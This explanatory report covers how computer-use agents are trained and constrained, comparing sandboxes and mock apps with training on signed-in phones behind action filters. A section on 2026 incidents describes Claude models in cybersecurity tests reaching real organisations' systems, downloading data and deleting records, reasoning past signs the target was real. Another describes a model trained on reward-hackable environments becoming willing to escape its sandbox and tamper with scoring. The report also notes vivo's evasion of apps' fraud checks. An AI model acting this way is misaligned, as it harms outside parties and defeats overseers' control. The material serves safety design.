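# Safety constraints for computer-use agents that learn on real accounts

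## How computer-use agents learn, and what changes on a real account

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates software through its graphical interface. It receives a picture of the screen and responds with clicks, taps and keystrokes, so it can in principle use any program that a person can, including the many with no programming interface. People want these agents to run errands such as filling in forms, comparing prices and changing bookings. Most of these errands require a real account, meaning a signed-in account on a working service, where changes affect actual data, money or people. Some developers now train agents on real accounts as well as releasing them there, which raises the question of what constraints should apply to an agent that is still learning.

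### The agent loop

Nearly all of these systems run on the same cycle, which Anthropic's developer documentation, *Computer use tool*, calls the "agent loop". An application sends the model a task and a screenshot. The model proposes an action, such as a left click at specific pixel coordinates. The application performs the action and sends back a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats until the model stops returning actions or reaches a limit on turns. The model chooses from a small set of actions. Anthropic's current version has 17, and the phone agent in the *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026), from the phone maker vivo, has 14. At each step, vivo's agent receives its rules, the user's goal, the full text of its earlier reasoning and actions, and only the last few screenshots, because images take a lot of computation to process.

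The model does not operate the software directly. It writes a request, and a separate program under the developer's control carries it out. The developer can therefore add a check before any request takes effect.

Anthropic's models often return several actions in one response, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot, which can complete a multistep operation in a single turn. Anthropic therefore tells developers who want a person to confirm consequential actions to run the check before each action in the batch. OpenAI recommends that its GPT-6 Astra model write short scripts to operate the interface, so one proposal may contain a loop of clicks.

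A screenshot also omits much of the system's state. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*, a survey by Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), models the agent's task as a partially observable decision process. The true state includes databases, files and network conditions, but the agent has to act on what appears on the screen. For example, a parcel may already have left the warehouse while the page still shows a Cancel button.

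### Imitation, then trial and error

Developers usually train these agents in two stages. In the first, imitation, the model trains on trajectories, which are recorded sequences of screens and actions from attempts at a task, and becomes more likely to repeat the recorded actions when it sees a similar screen. *PhoneBuddy* (Tang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a Tencent project, began with 950,758 recorded action steps. Imitation takes little compute and is stable, and without it the second stage has little to learn from. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book about failed training runs, describes a search agent whose queries were all malformed, so every attempt scored the same until a short round of imitation on a few hundred good examples.

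An agent trained by imitation can struggle to recover from a mistake, because one wrong click takes it to a screen that the recordings do not cover, where its next guess is likely to be worse. Hu and colleagues give the standard result that if the agent errs at a rate ε per step over a task of H steps, the expected number of mistakes grows in proportion to Hε, but the worst-case performance loss can grow in proportion to H²ε. Doubling the length of a task therefore doubles the expected number of mistakes and can quadruple the worst-case loss.

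In reinforcement learning, the agent makes its own attempts, called rollouts, and a program or a judge scores each one afterwards. Training then makes the actions in the better rollouts more likely. Nobody has to supply the correct sequence of clicks, and two different routes to the same result can both earn the full score. In *Qwen-CUA* (2026), each training task consists of an instruction, a reproducible starting state, and an executable check that inspects the final state and returns a score between 0 and 1.

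Even scoring is difficult in real apps, because the facts that determine whether a task succeeded are often stored on a company's server. Tang and colleagues had one language model write a list of criteria for each task and another check the trajectory against it. A rollout counted as a success only if it met every criterion.

The most common way to turn such scores into learning on live rollouts is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which Verma traces to the DeepSeekMath paper of 2024. A score of 0.7 means little on its own, since it might be a triumph on a hard task or a fumble on an easy one. Older methods train a second network to predict what score to expect. GRPO runs the same task several times and uses the group's own average as the yardstick. For a group of G rollouts with scores r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

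$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. Take four attempts that score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is also 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training raises the probability of what the model wrote in the two successes and lowers it for the two failures, with a cap on how far a single update can move. If all four score the same, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group.

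The basic formula gives one number to a whole rollout, so a useless step in a successful rollout gets the same credit as the step that solved the task. The *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* adds a second term, for which a judge marks every step as necessary, useless or harmful to the task.

A more serious limit is that anything the score leaves out does not affect the update. If the check covers only whether the agent reached the goal, a reckless success and a careful one get the same advantage. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) argues that recent computer-use agents generally have this problem, because their training signals centre on finishing the task and offer little supervision for recognising risk.

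### Why exploration is the difficulty

An agent learns nothing from a group of rollouts that all get the same score, so the rollouts have to differ. Trainers sample the model's actions with some randomness, and the agent tries actions that nobody chose for it. This is intended, but it also means the agent can find a button that nobody thought about. Hu and colleagues say an untrained agent on a live system might delete a user's data, send emails, or make payments. Verma warns that if you point such an agent at a working submit button, you may "fire an irreversible action ten thousand times at 3 a.m."

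None of this matters much in a resettable environment, where the next rollout begins from the same clean state, but a real account can't be reset. Tang and colleagues, who trained on real phones, report slower rollouts, state that is hard to restore, less reliable checking, and side effects that are sometimes permanent.

Apart from the risk of harm, GRPO is hard to use on a real account because it compares attempts at the same task from the same starting point, and each attempt can change the account. Suppose the task is to cancel an order and the group has eight rollouts. If the first one succeeds, the other seven have no order left to cancel. To keep the comparison fair, someone has to place eight orders or maintain eight matching accounts, and do it again for the next group.

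### One order, three mistakes

Suppose a user with three open orders at an online shop asks an agent to cancel one, a pair of headphones. The agent should open the list of orders, find the headphones, press Cancel and confirm.

An agent might open the wrong page, such as the account settings. Pressing Back undoes that completely. The agent probably needs to make mistakes like this in training to learn recovery, which means noticing that a task has gone off course and returning to a state from which it can still finish.

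The agent might cancel all three orders. This is partly reversible, because the user can reorder the other two items if the shop still has them, though at today's price and with a later delivery date.

Or it might press "Buy again" beside the headphones and immediately pay for a second pair. Getting the money back depends on the shop's refund rules. If the software offers no way to reverse the payment, the purchase is an irreversible action, like sending a message.

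To the program that executes them, all three mistakes are clicks at a pair of coordinates, perhaps a centimetre apart on the screen.

Errors like the mass cancellation are common. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) presents 45 desktop tasks with harmless instructions, in surroundings altered so that a careless route would break a safety constraint while a safe route stayed open. An agent with no filter completed all the tasks, 62.2 percent safely and 37.8 percent unsafely, so a check for completion alone would have given it a perfect score.

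### Four places for a constraint

To keep these mistakes from doing harm, a developer can start with the environment and give the agent a sandbox, which is an isolated machine or a copy of a service. The developer can reset the sandbox, and the agent's actions have no effect outside it. For the shop, this would be a mock app, a working imitation with its own stored orders and automatic checks of whether a task is done, and all three mistakes would be harmless there.

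Microsoft's browser agent in *Fara-1.5* (2026) can run in "sandboxed browsers" that put a barrier between the browser and the user's computer. The barrier protects the files on that computer, but not the real accounts the browser is logged in to. If the agent cancels an order, the shop's server will process the cancellation whichever machine the click came from.

The developer can also place a constraint in the account's permissions. If the developer removes the stored payment card and leaves no other means of paying, the agent cannot buy the second pair of headphones, whatever it clicks. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* gives a similar example from office software, where a company can deploy an agent with read-only access to a database far more broadly than one that can write to it. But permissions tend to be coarse. An ordinary shopping account lets its user cancel any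 order, so unless the shop offers finer controls, the developer cannot permit the agent to cancel one order while blocking it from cancelling the other two.

Finer judgements need an action filter, a program outside the agent that inspects each proposed action and lets it run, blocks it or refers it to a person. Google's developer guide *Computer Use* describes an internal safety system that either allows a proposed action or requires the user's confirmation. A much stricter sample program from OpenAI, which runs on a toy page about a parcel, permits only screenshots and left clicks inside one control. It also measures the control's position again just before clicking, in case the page has moved since the approval.

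The *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* describes a filter on vivo's training phones that blocks actions involving private data, money or prohibited content. Rules like these should block the payment and allow the agent to open the wrong page, and both outcomes are right. Cancelling every order is harder to filter because pressing Cancel is correct for one order in the list and wrong for the next. To tell them apart, a filter needs the user's instruction as well as the screen.

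The last place for a safety constraint is the agent's own training. Microsoft trained *Fara-1.5* to stop and ask when information is missing, when the task is ambiguous, or when the next step is an irreversible action that the user has not authorised. vivo's agent has one action for asking the user a question and another for handing over control before a step such as a payment or a deletion. It learns when to use each by imitation, and a penalty during reinforcement learning discourages it from drifting from what it learned. An agent trained well in this way would ask before cancelling three orders.

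Anthropic points out that training shapes what an agent tends to do but does not change what it is able to do. An agent that is still learning on a real account may also not yet have the good habits that training is meant to produce.

### Blocking and logging

Blocking prevents an action from taking effect, while logging only records it. If a filter blocks the second and third cancellations, the user still has those two orders, which a log alone would not have saved. But someone can read a log later, find the pattern and change a rule. A block also leaves no mark in the shopping account, so without a log nobody would know that the agent had proposed the action.

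Google advises developers to restrict which sites an agent may visit and what it may do there. As a separate precaution, it advises them to log prompts, screenshots, proposed actions, safety responses and the actions the agent carried out. A violation log is narrower. It records only actions, proposed or carried out, that break a written rule about what the agent may do, with enough context for someone to review each one.

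When an action is blocked, there may be no new screen to send back to the agent. Google leaves it to developers to return some other feedback or end the session, and during training that choice also affects what the agent learns.

### Three views

Developers disagree about which constraint to rely on most. Verma calls it non-negotiable that an agent does its trial and error in a sandbox, never on the live system. The *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* argues that only real conditions prepare an agent for release, and so favours training on signed-in phones with a filter to block dangerous actions. Anthropic, writing more about released products than about training, puts most of its effort into limiting what the agent can reach, because any method that judges behaviour will sometimes miss something.

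In practice, people combine these approaches. Tang and colleagues trained one of their agents on real phones and mock apps together. Verma wants rate limits, human confirmation and audit logs once an agent goes live.

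## The case for keeping training in sandboxes and mock apps

Verma's rule that trial and error belongs in a sandbox also covers the test runs that developers carry out during reinforcement learning. Besides a copy of the site or a mock back end, it allows a dry-run mode, where the software goes through the steps of an action without committing it. Verma's book turns the rule into a ladder of stages:

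| Stage | What the agent may touch | Irreversible actions | Human confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Recorded trajectories | No | No |
| Preference tuning | Records, and pairs of passed and failed actions | No | No |
| Reinforcement learning | Sandbox or mock back end | No | No |
| Staging evaluation | Dry-run mode | No | Maybe |
| Production | Live system | Only with limits on scope and rate | Yes, for risky actions |

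Preference tuning uses pairs of actions that the agent might take on the same page. A checking program has passed one and rejected the other, and training makes the model favour the one that passed.

The main reason to keep training in sandboxes is that training can repeat a mistake many times. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang et al., 2026) describes the platform on which the Chinese company DeepSeek trains its agents, where a single job may request up to 32,000 sandboxes. If an agent wrongly pressed "Buy again" in one rollout out of a thousand, a batch of 32,000 rollouts on real accounts would contain about 32 unwanted purchases, and a training run has many batches. The model couldn't learn from the first of these purchases in time to avoid the others in the batch, because the rollouts run side by side and the model changes only after the trainer has scored them.

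A faulty score makes this worse. Verma gives the example of a check that tests whether the agent submitted a form but not whether the values were right. Training on that check makes the agent submit forms more often, correct or not. In a sandbox, the developer gets a misleading score and fixes the check, but on a live site, the agent would submit more and more wrong forms until somebody noticed.

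Some of the harm would also fall on people who have no part in the training. Chae, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, point out that an exploring agent may interfere with a site's other users and break the platform's rules. A developer can accept the risk to a test account, but the sellers who pack the unwanted orders have not agreed to any risk. Sites also use CAPTCHAs and other measures to block automated visitors.

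Sandboxes are also plentiful. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) describes an Alibaba system that can run up to 10,000 of them at once, compared with a little over 100 real phones. Nobody has to stop the agent from making a mistake in a sandbox, so it can cancel all three orders and learn from the low score.

### How a sandbox works

Each rollout starts with its own machine. The lightest kind is a container, which has separate files and programs but shares the core of the host's operating system. A virtual machine runs its own operating system, which isolates it more strongly but takes more memory and makes it slower to start. DeepSeek's platform offers both, and Huang and colleagues recommend small virtual machines for computer use and full ones for Android or anything else that needs a complete commercial operating system.

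The machine starts from a snapshot, a saved copy of its state with the right programs, files and data already in place. Storing a complete copy for every rollout is expensive. Yan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Sandbox*, instead keep one shared base and record only what each rollout changes. In simplified form, the data that environment *i* sees is

$$V_i = b \oplus \delta_i$$

where *b* is the base, which nothing can alter, δᵢ is the private set of changes made in that environment, and ⊕ means that the changes lie over the base. A reset goes back to *b* with no changes. A fork copies the current δᵢ, so that several rollouts can continue separately from the same point. If Wᵢ is everything that environment *i* can write to, isolation requires that no two environments overlap:

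$$W_i \cap W_j = \emptyset \quad \text{for } i \neq j$$

For GRPO, the trainer can fork the shop eight times, so that every rollout in the group starts with the headphones still on order. Yan and colleagues measured up to 6.2 times as many rollouts in a given time as with ordinary containers, and agents trained on the two systems scored within one percentage point of each other on three benchmarks. The developer has to find every place where an app keeps changeable data, or changes made in one rollout can affect another.

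Restoring a snapshot resets only what is inside the machine, so it does not bring back an order cancelled in a real shop. The service therefore has to run inside the machine too. Developers can install real desktop software there, but for a website somebody has to build an imitation. Coding agents have made that cheap. Chae and colleagues used one to recreate 149 websites from screenshots, at an average of 83.5 minutes and $3.60 per site, including the cost of writing tasks.

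In *CUA-Gym*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) built 94 mock web apps with a common control interface. A training program can use it to load a starting state, read the current state and reset the app. The same mock mail app can open on an empty inbox for one task and on a large backlog for another. Each session's changes are kept separate, so many rollouts can use one copy of the app without affecting each other.

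Next the developer closes the network. On DeepSeek's platform, every sandbox has its own list of permitted connections, and the sandboxes sit on a separate network from the training servers, with a single gateway between them. The list has to be right, and a "closed" network can in practice have exceptions: a sample configuration in the paper by Huang and colleagues allows one public software registry and blocks another. Two other training systems add precautions. *LEGO-RL* (2026), which trains coding agents, keeps the network rules in a separate component that the agent cannot modify, and puts the software needed for tests in the sandbox beforehand so nothing has to be fetched from outside. *InfiX-V1* (2026) also isolates credentials, since a password left in the sandbox would give any agent that found a way online access to a real account.

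When the rollout ends, a program reads the stored state. For the headphones task, it would check that the shop's database lists that order as cancelled, the other two as open, and no new payment. Wang and colleagues' interface can return the difference between the states before and after the rollout, so a check can catch unrequested changes, including ones that never appeared on the screen. A developer can't run such a check on a real shop because they can't read its database.

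These checks are also sometimes wrong. Four graduate students examined a small sample of Chae and colleagues' tasks and found that the automatic check was correct in 76 percent of cases. The most common cause of error was the reset, which sometimes refilled the database with different random data, so the expected answer no longer matched. Rerunning the validation program fixes this fault.

### How PhoneWorld rebuilds an app

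Imitating a large consumer app is harder because the developer of the imitation has neither the app's code nor its data. *PhoneWorld* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for turning screenshots and recorded trajectories from a real app into a working Android imitation. Tang and colleagues used the resulting collection of mock apps, Tencent's PhoneWorld.

The researchers first identify which parts of the app matter. A vision model sorts the screenshots into about 25 to 30 page types, such as search pages and profiles. The researchers then count how often each type appears in the recordings and how often one type follows another, which gives a map of the app weighted by use. They also write down what the important actions change. For example, adding an item to a shopping cart has to update both the list of items and the quantity.

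Based on these counts, the most visited pages and the paths between them are built first, then pages that extend common tasks, then a selection of rarer features. For each page, a model writes a specification of the layout, the controls, where each control leads and what it saves. In the imitation of Douban, a Chinese review site, rating a film has to save both the stars and the short review the app requires.

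The app stores content that never changes, such as films or products, separately from a small database that records what the agent does, including its favourites, messages, cart contents and orders. A reset restores that database to the same snapshot before every task. When the agent sends a message, the app adds a record to the database, but nobody receives it.

A coding agent writes the app from the specification, installs it, tries the main functions and repairs what fails. People then test the result. The last step is to generate tasks together with their checks, so that every item a task mentions exists in the app and every outcome can be read from the database or the computer-use agent's answer. Liu and colleagues have built 34 apps this way, with 7,936 tasks.

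One of the tasks is to find a group called "Project Group" in an imitation of the messaging app QQ and mark it as a favourite. The agent passes if the table of favourites contains a record of that group. As published, the rule would also pass an agent that marked three other groups along the way. A mock app makes it possible to score unwanted side effects, but someone still has to write a rule for them.

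Liu and colleagues tested how closely four mock apps match the real ones, using 6,442 page visits recorded in the real apps. Pages that exist in the mock accounted for 97.7 percent of those visits. Pages that the agent can also reach and use accounted for 92.4 percent, and pages where the main action has the right effect accounted for 73.0 percent. In the weakest mock app, that last figure was 51.0 percent.

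Building mock apps around the most frequently used pages is sensible for teaching common errands, but it leaves out rarely opened pages first, probably including the page for closing an account. An agent may therefore get little practice where a mistake would be serious. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* also lists pop-ups, permission requests and unstable networks among the things sandboxes do not fully capture, and Tang and colleagues treat mock apps as a complement to real phones, not a replacement.

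A defender of sandboxes can accept all of this and still argue that the solution is to build a better copy. Rare and dangerous pages are the ones a developer would least want an untrained agent to explore on a real account, and a team can deliberately include them in a sandbox.

### When a sandbox is not sealed

This argument assumes that nothing inside the sandbox can reach the outside. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reports that in six of those runs Claude models went online and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.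 A later search found a fourth incident, from January.

The models in these incidents were taking cybersecurity tests, not learning to operate a screen as computer-use agents do. Their task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had removed the safeguards that block cyberattacks in its released products, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do without them. The incidents are therefore poor evidence of how often an agent practising on a mock shop would attack anyone, but much better evidence about sandboxes.

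The prompts described the test environment as a simulation with no internet access, but the environment, which belonged to an outside partner, Irregular, was connected. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither noticed until the July review. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction that the models did not "escape", because the connection was there all along.

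The models caused real damage. Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk from a company that happened to have the same name as the fictional target, and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 put software online that ran on 15 outside systems. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had detected anything.

The models responded differently to signs that their environment was real. Opus 4.7 recognised that the company existed and carried on. Mythos 5 considered that the environment might be real, but reasoned its way back to believing it was a simulation. An internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, but it usually continued when Anthropic reran it from points in the same transcript.

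Anthropic at first considered this closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, but later attributed the behaviour partly to biased reasoning, with the models interpreting evidence in whatever way let them continue, and partly to recklessness in pursuit of the task. It also believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

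That last judgement matters most for the choice between sandboxes and real accounts. The misconfiguration put the models in contact with working services while everyone thought the models were practising. An agent that trains on a real account has that contact from the start. The incidents therefore give no reason to prefer live training, but they do mean that a developer cannot assume an environment is isolated because it is called a sandbox.

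### More than one layer

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. When that configuration was wrong, there was no other safeguard. Anthropic now wants several layers, including explicit limits in the prompt, a routine for confirming that a sandbox is sealed, and monitoring that can intervene during a run.

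It advises outside testers to give a sandbox for cyber tests no internet access by default and only one outside connection, to the model itself, with the access keys for that connection stored elsewhere. Testers should verify this setup before every evaluation. They should also ask the model beforehand to look for a way out, and to stop and report if it finds one, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox.

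Anthropic tells testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", and not as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If the claim is false but the model believes it, the model has reason to treat any system it reaches as part of the exercise and keep going. An instruction still applies when the network settings are wrong. In a mock shop, the equivalent would be to tell the agent to use only the shop at a given address, instead of assuring it that no real money is involved.

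Anthropic's experiments give some support to the idea that it is better to spell out a model's permissions than the nature of its environment. When researchers edited the Opus 4.7 transcripts to add clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Making it clearer to Mythos 5 that its surroundings were real changed little until the evidence was unambiguous. The comparison is only suggestive, because the models and situations were different.

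A mock app shares a real service's name and resembles it by design. If the network is accidentally left open, an agent that cannot finish its task in the mock app may find the real service. To guard against confusion between the two, Liu and colleagues plan to release PhoneWorld with separate package names, made-up data, "Mock" labels where appropriate and emulators that run offline.

The other is that Anthropic asks testers to confirm that every task has a solution, because agents faced with an impossible task often look for a workaround. Impossible tasks are not rare in generated environments. About one in ten of the tasks sampled from Chae and colleagues' recreated websites could not be carried out as described. Wang and colleagues try to remove such tasks by having a capable model attempt every task before it enters the training set.

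A sealed sandbox does not stop an agent from learning bad behavior inside it. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 of its own training environments where cheating could earn the reward. In later simulations, the model was willing to break out of its sandbox, attack other systems and tamper with its own scoring. Another language model simulated the tools, so no real system was at risk, and Anthropic's released models did not behave as badly in the same cybersecurity scenarios. But flawed environments had also reached ordinary training. During a month-long freeze that began in April 2026, Anthropic flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in its production mix for faults such as exploitable rewards, broken tasks and misconfiguration, and put them back only after repairing them.

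## The case for training on signed-in devices behind an action filter

An agent trained in a sandbox may never see a login expire, even if the developer has sealed the sandbox and repaired its scoring. Partly for this reason, three Chinese companies (Alibaba and the phone makers vivo and Xiaomi) now train phone agents on physical phones. vivo takes the strongest position. Its *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* sets out the principle "Every Rollout Is Real", which means the agent practises in the conditions it will work in, with current apps, a live network and signed-in accounts. An action filter is supposed to prevent harm during this practice.

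### What a copied app leaves out

vivo's argument starts with the situations in which released agents fail. Many have little to do with the task itself: a CAPTCHA appears, a login expires, an advertisement covers the page, or the network stalls. Others come from "risk control", the fraud checks that apps run on accounts and devices, which may demand extra verification when activity looks automated. vivo doubts that any sandbox can reproduce this mixture.

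Installing the real app in a sandbox often fails too. Cao, Duan, Fu and colleagues explain in *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) that many commercial apps detect emulators (programs that imitate a phone on a computer) and do not run reliably on them.

Mock apps also go out of date. *Learning Reliable GUI Agents Under Imperfect Priors* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared old and new versions of 20 popular apps and found that only 44 percent of 176 tasks kept the same route after an update. In the others, a step had appeared or vanished, a button had a new name, or the task started from a different place. A training phone can install the update, but somebody has to rebuild a mock app.

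For the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report*, Alibaba's researchers reviewed every failure of an earlier model, Qwen 3.7 Plus, on two sets of real-phone tasks. Pop-ups, paywalls, CAPTCHAs and blank pages accounted for 18.2 percent of the failures. Another 24.7 percent came from misreading a page, such as mistaking the grey hint in a search box for typed text. The researchers attribute these failures to a lack of practice on physical phones. The tally fits that explanation, but they did not test it by retraining the same model on phones to see whether these failures went away.

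Developers can stage some of these conditions. According to the *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report*, vivo interrupts tasks on its phones with push notifications, low-battery warnings or network cuts, and records how the agent recovers. vivo says it cannot stage expired logins, CAPTCHAs or payment checks this way, so it collected about 5,000 samples of such states. The agent learns from these samples to close what it can safely skip and to hand over to a person when it meets something like a CAPTCHA.

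A defender of sandboxes could reply that these samples weaken the case for live practice. If the agent should stop at a CAPTCHA, it can learn to do so from recordings, without exploring freely on anyone's account. Live practice is more useful when the agent should find its own way past an obstacle that nobody has recorded. vivo argues for reinforcement learning in general on the grounds that recordings cover only a fraction of what can go wrong on a real phone.

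### One action, from the model to the phone

The *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* describes a training environment with three layers. The model is at the top. The middle layer is a scheduling service that lets the training program use three commands, "reset", "step" and "close", and hides the details of the phones so that many can run in parallel. The bottom layer consists of hundreds of phones, covering various phone models. A small program on each phone carries out the actions and sends back the new screen.

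Suppose the task is again to cancel the order for headphones. The training program requests a reset and receives a starting screen. The model proposes a click on Cancel, which the training program submits as a "step". vivo's safety audit checks the click before the phone performs it. If the click passes, the phone performs it, the app contacts the shop's server, and the phone returns the next screen.

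The safety audit is the action filter, which checks every action and blocks those that involve private data, money or prohibited content. vivo doesn't specify which layer it runs in. Some of the model's actions are shorthand that software on the phone expands into ordinary operations. The "open" action, for instance, describes a kind of app, and the phone picks an installed one that fits. Another action sets a scrolling date picker to a chosen value in one call. The filter could check either the shorthand or the resulting operations, depending on whether it runs before or after the expansion.

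In each round of training, vivo runs eight tasks with eight attempts each, and an attempt can last 20 steps, so the audit may have to check as many as 1,280 actions. If one action in a hundred were dangerous and the audit missed one in a hundred of those, a dangerous action would get through about once every eight rounds.

When vivo's phones collect recordings automatically, the control system stops background apps and clears the target app's stored data before each new task. This gives the next attempt a clean start on the phone, but it cannot undo changes already made on the shop's server.

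vivo has two other checks, at opposite ends of the process. For its most reliable recordings, a person confirms or corrects each action before the phone carries it out. This is much stricter than an automatic filter and far too slow for thousands of exploratory attempts. The other check comes after an attempt has finished, when vivo decides which recordings the agent should imitate. Three evaluators apply a shared checklist that covers direct payments, sensitive permissions, access to private data and dangerous irreversible operations. If any one of them finds a violation, the attempt counts as a failure, whatever the other two conclude. That keeps a reckless success from becoming a model answer, but it comes too late to protect the account.

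### Why the same audit ships in the product

vivo uses the audit from its released product during training, so the safeguard that protects its own phones also protects customers. The arrangement has a further advantage. If a developer removed the filter at release, customers would depend on habits that the agent had formed while something else was stopping its worst mistakes. If the developer added a filter only at release, the agent would run into blocks it had never met. Training also exercises the filter heavily, and a payment that slips through on a company phone is a fault the developer can fix before a customer encounters it. For that, someone has to review what the filter allowed as well as what it stopped, and the *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* does not describe such a review.

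Using the same filter in training and in the product also means that both have its gaps. If the audit wrongly allows a harmful action that leads to a higher score, training makes the agent take that action more often, and the product won't block it.

An agent can train without ever buying anything, but a customer may want it to order lunch. If the filter stops the agent from paying, someone else has to, so vivo teaches the agent to hand the phone back to the user at that point.

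### Teaching the agent to stop by itself

vivo's agent has two actions for involving the user. It uses "clarify" when the instruction has a gap. If the user asks it to cancel the headphones and there are two such orders, it should ask which one, put everything it needs to know into a single question, and continue from the same screen after the answer. It uses "call_user" when the instruction is clear but the next step has a consequence that only the user may accept, such as a payment or a deletion. It then stops at that screen, explains what the user has to decide, and gives up control.

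The agent learns when to use each from recordings that experts have checked. Timing is the hard part, because an agent that asks before every click is little help.

To test this, vivo built a benchmark of 150 tasks in 40 apps. Nearly 40 percent of the tasks require the agent to involve the user. An agent fails a task if it proceeds past a decision about money or private data without using "call_user", even if it appears to have finished. When the agent should refuse a request, either refusing or asking a question counts as success. vivo's more basic benchmark has no refusal tasks, and the company acknowledges that a reckless model could do well on it.

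The *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* gives vivo's agent a score of 87.4 percent on the stricter benchmark, against 82.3 percent for the best competing model. Tencent's PhoneBuddy scored 39.0 percent on it, after scoring 83.2 percent on a public benchmark that runs on emulators. vivo concludes that being good at carrying out tasks does not give an agent the judgement to stop. That is plausible, but vivo designed the test around its own models' failures and trained its agent for the same behaviour, so its agent probably had some advantage. The overall score also combines ordinary errands with tasks where the agent should ask or refuse, so it does not show how often the agent continued past a payment step without asking.

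Other companies' results suggest that agents do not learn this reliably. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* includes a failure to use rare but important actions, among them "ask_user", in its list of recurring errors. The model falls back on a common action such as a click. Alibaba tries to correct this with a separate round of training that scores individual actions:

$$r_t = F_t\,(w_{\text{type}}C_t + w_{\text{arg}}C_tQ_t - \lambda_{\text{sens}}S_t - \lambda_{\text{rep}}L_t)$$

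F is 1 if the action at step t has a valid format and 0 if not, C measures whether it is the right kind of action, and Q measures how accurate its details are. S is a penalty for an incorrect sensitive action, and L is a penalty for repetition. The w and λ terms set how much each part counts. If the model clicks Pay when it should have asked, it earns nothing for C and loses points through S.

Xiaomi's agent completed 72.0 percent of the company's real-phone tasks, but only 43.8 percent of the 16 on safety and reflection. The best model Cao and colleagues tested scored 62.5 percent on those 16. With so few tasks, each one changes the score by more than six points. Seven are requests the agent should refuse, such as deleting the user's account on the social network Weibo, and nine test whether it notices that a task is impossible.

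Xiaomi also defines 14 situations in which its agent should stop or hand over control. One is a payment page that requires a password, a fingerprint or a similar check. This rule works when the app asks for such a check, but a "Buy again" button may charge a stored card without one. The agent would then have to recognise the danger from the button alone.

### Keeping real accounts usable

Running hundreds of signed-in phones is difficult even when the agent behaves well. Accounts get signed out, apps flag activity as suspicious, and phones go offline. Cao and colleagues therefore use physical phones as Xiaomi's main environment, and sandboxes for apps that run reliably in them and for experiments that need the same starting state every time.

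Before a phone joins the pool, Xiaomi installs the apps, signs in to the accounts and "warms them up", which usually means using a new account for a while so that it looks ordinary. Each phone then has a profile listing its screen size, installed apps, available accounts and "risk-control level". This level appears to mean how suspicious the phone or account has come to look to the apps, not how dangerous the next action would be.

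Phones request tasks when they are idle, and the scheduler gives them only tasks that match their current profile. A central program that sent tasks out might choose a phone whose login had just expired. A phone that has triggered an app's fraud checks can enter a cooldown period before it takes more work. When a login expires or a verification page appears, a staff member can view the phone's screen in a browser, take control and fix the problem.

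These measures keep the phones working, but none would stop the agent from clicking "Buy again". Xiaomi describes no action filter for its training phones. In its benchmark, the company uses test accounts and ends payment tasks at the final confirmation page. A run scores zero if the agent messages the wrong person, deletes data or makes an unauthorised payment, but this penalty comes only after the agent has acted.

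Alibaba's phones cover more than 150 apps. One phone can run several apps at once on separate virtual displays, which raised the rate of attempts by a factor of about 20. If a phone develops a fault, the scheduler stops using it until a person has inspected it. For safety, the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* describes a User Agent that supplies missing information, obtains explicit confirmation for steps that involve payments or sensitive data, and passes CAPTCHAs to a person. Alibaba's description of the phones includes no separate program that would block a payment if the model never asked for confirmation, and failing to ask is one of the errors Alibaba found.

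Real accounts also limit what an agent can practise. In its benchmark on these phones, Alibaba avoids tasks that depend on a particular past order, the contents of a shopping cart or a bank card, because it cannot reliably restore those conditions. That would exclude cancelling the headphone order. Physical phones supply realistic pop-ups and logins, but they are poorly suited to repeating tasks in which a mistake changes something valuable.

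### The services and other people

Chae and colleagues warned that exploring agents may break a platform's rules, and vivo's data collection shows how this could happen. The *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* describes automatic collection on phones with their own SIM cards on independent mobile networks. The system also imitates the acceleration of a human finger, with the stated aim of evading apps' fraud checks. This may breach some apps' terms of use, which vivo does not discuss. Neither vivo nor Xiaomi mentions having permission from the services. Evading fraud checks is also in tension with the case for realism, since vivo chose physical phones partly because sandboxes lack those checks.

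A company can use test accounts to protect its customers' money and data, but the people who see what those accounts send and post are real. One task in Xiaomi's benchmark ends with a private message to Lei Jun, the company's founder. vivo shows its agent publishing a post on Weibo, and Alibaba shows its agent correcting a weight-loss video in a public comment. One such post does little harm, but if a developer trained an agent on a posting task using GRPO with vivo's settings, the agent could publish eight posts, one for each attempt in the group.

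An ordinary message may also fall outside vivo's filter. The filter covers private data, money and prohibited content, and a polite note to the wrong person might not involve any of them. Blocking an action also doesn't keep other people's information out of the training data, because the phone has already captured the screen and vivo retains every trajectory from reinforcement learning. Cao and colleagues describe one precaution at Xiaomi, which removes names, phone numbers and order numbers from failed runs before its annotators see them.

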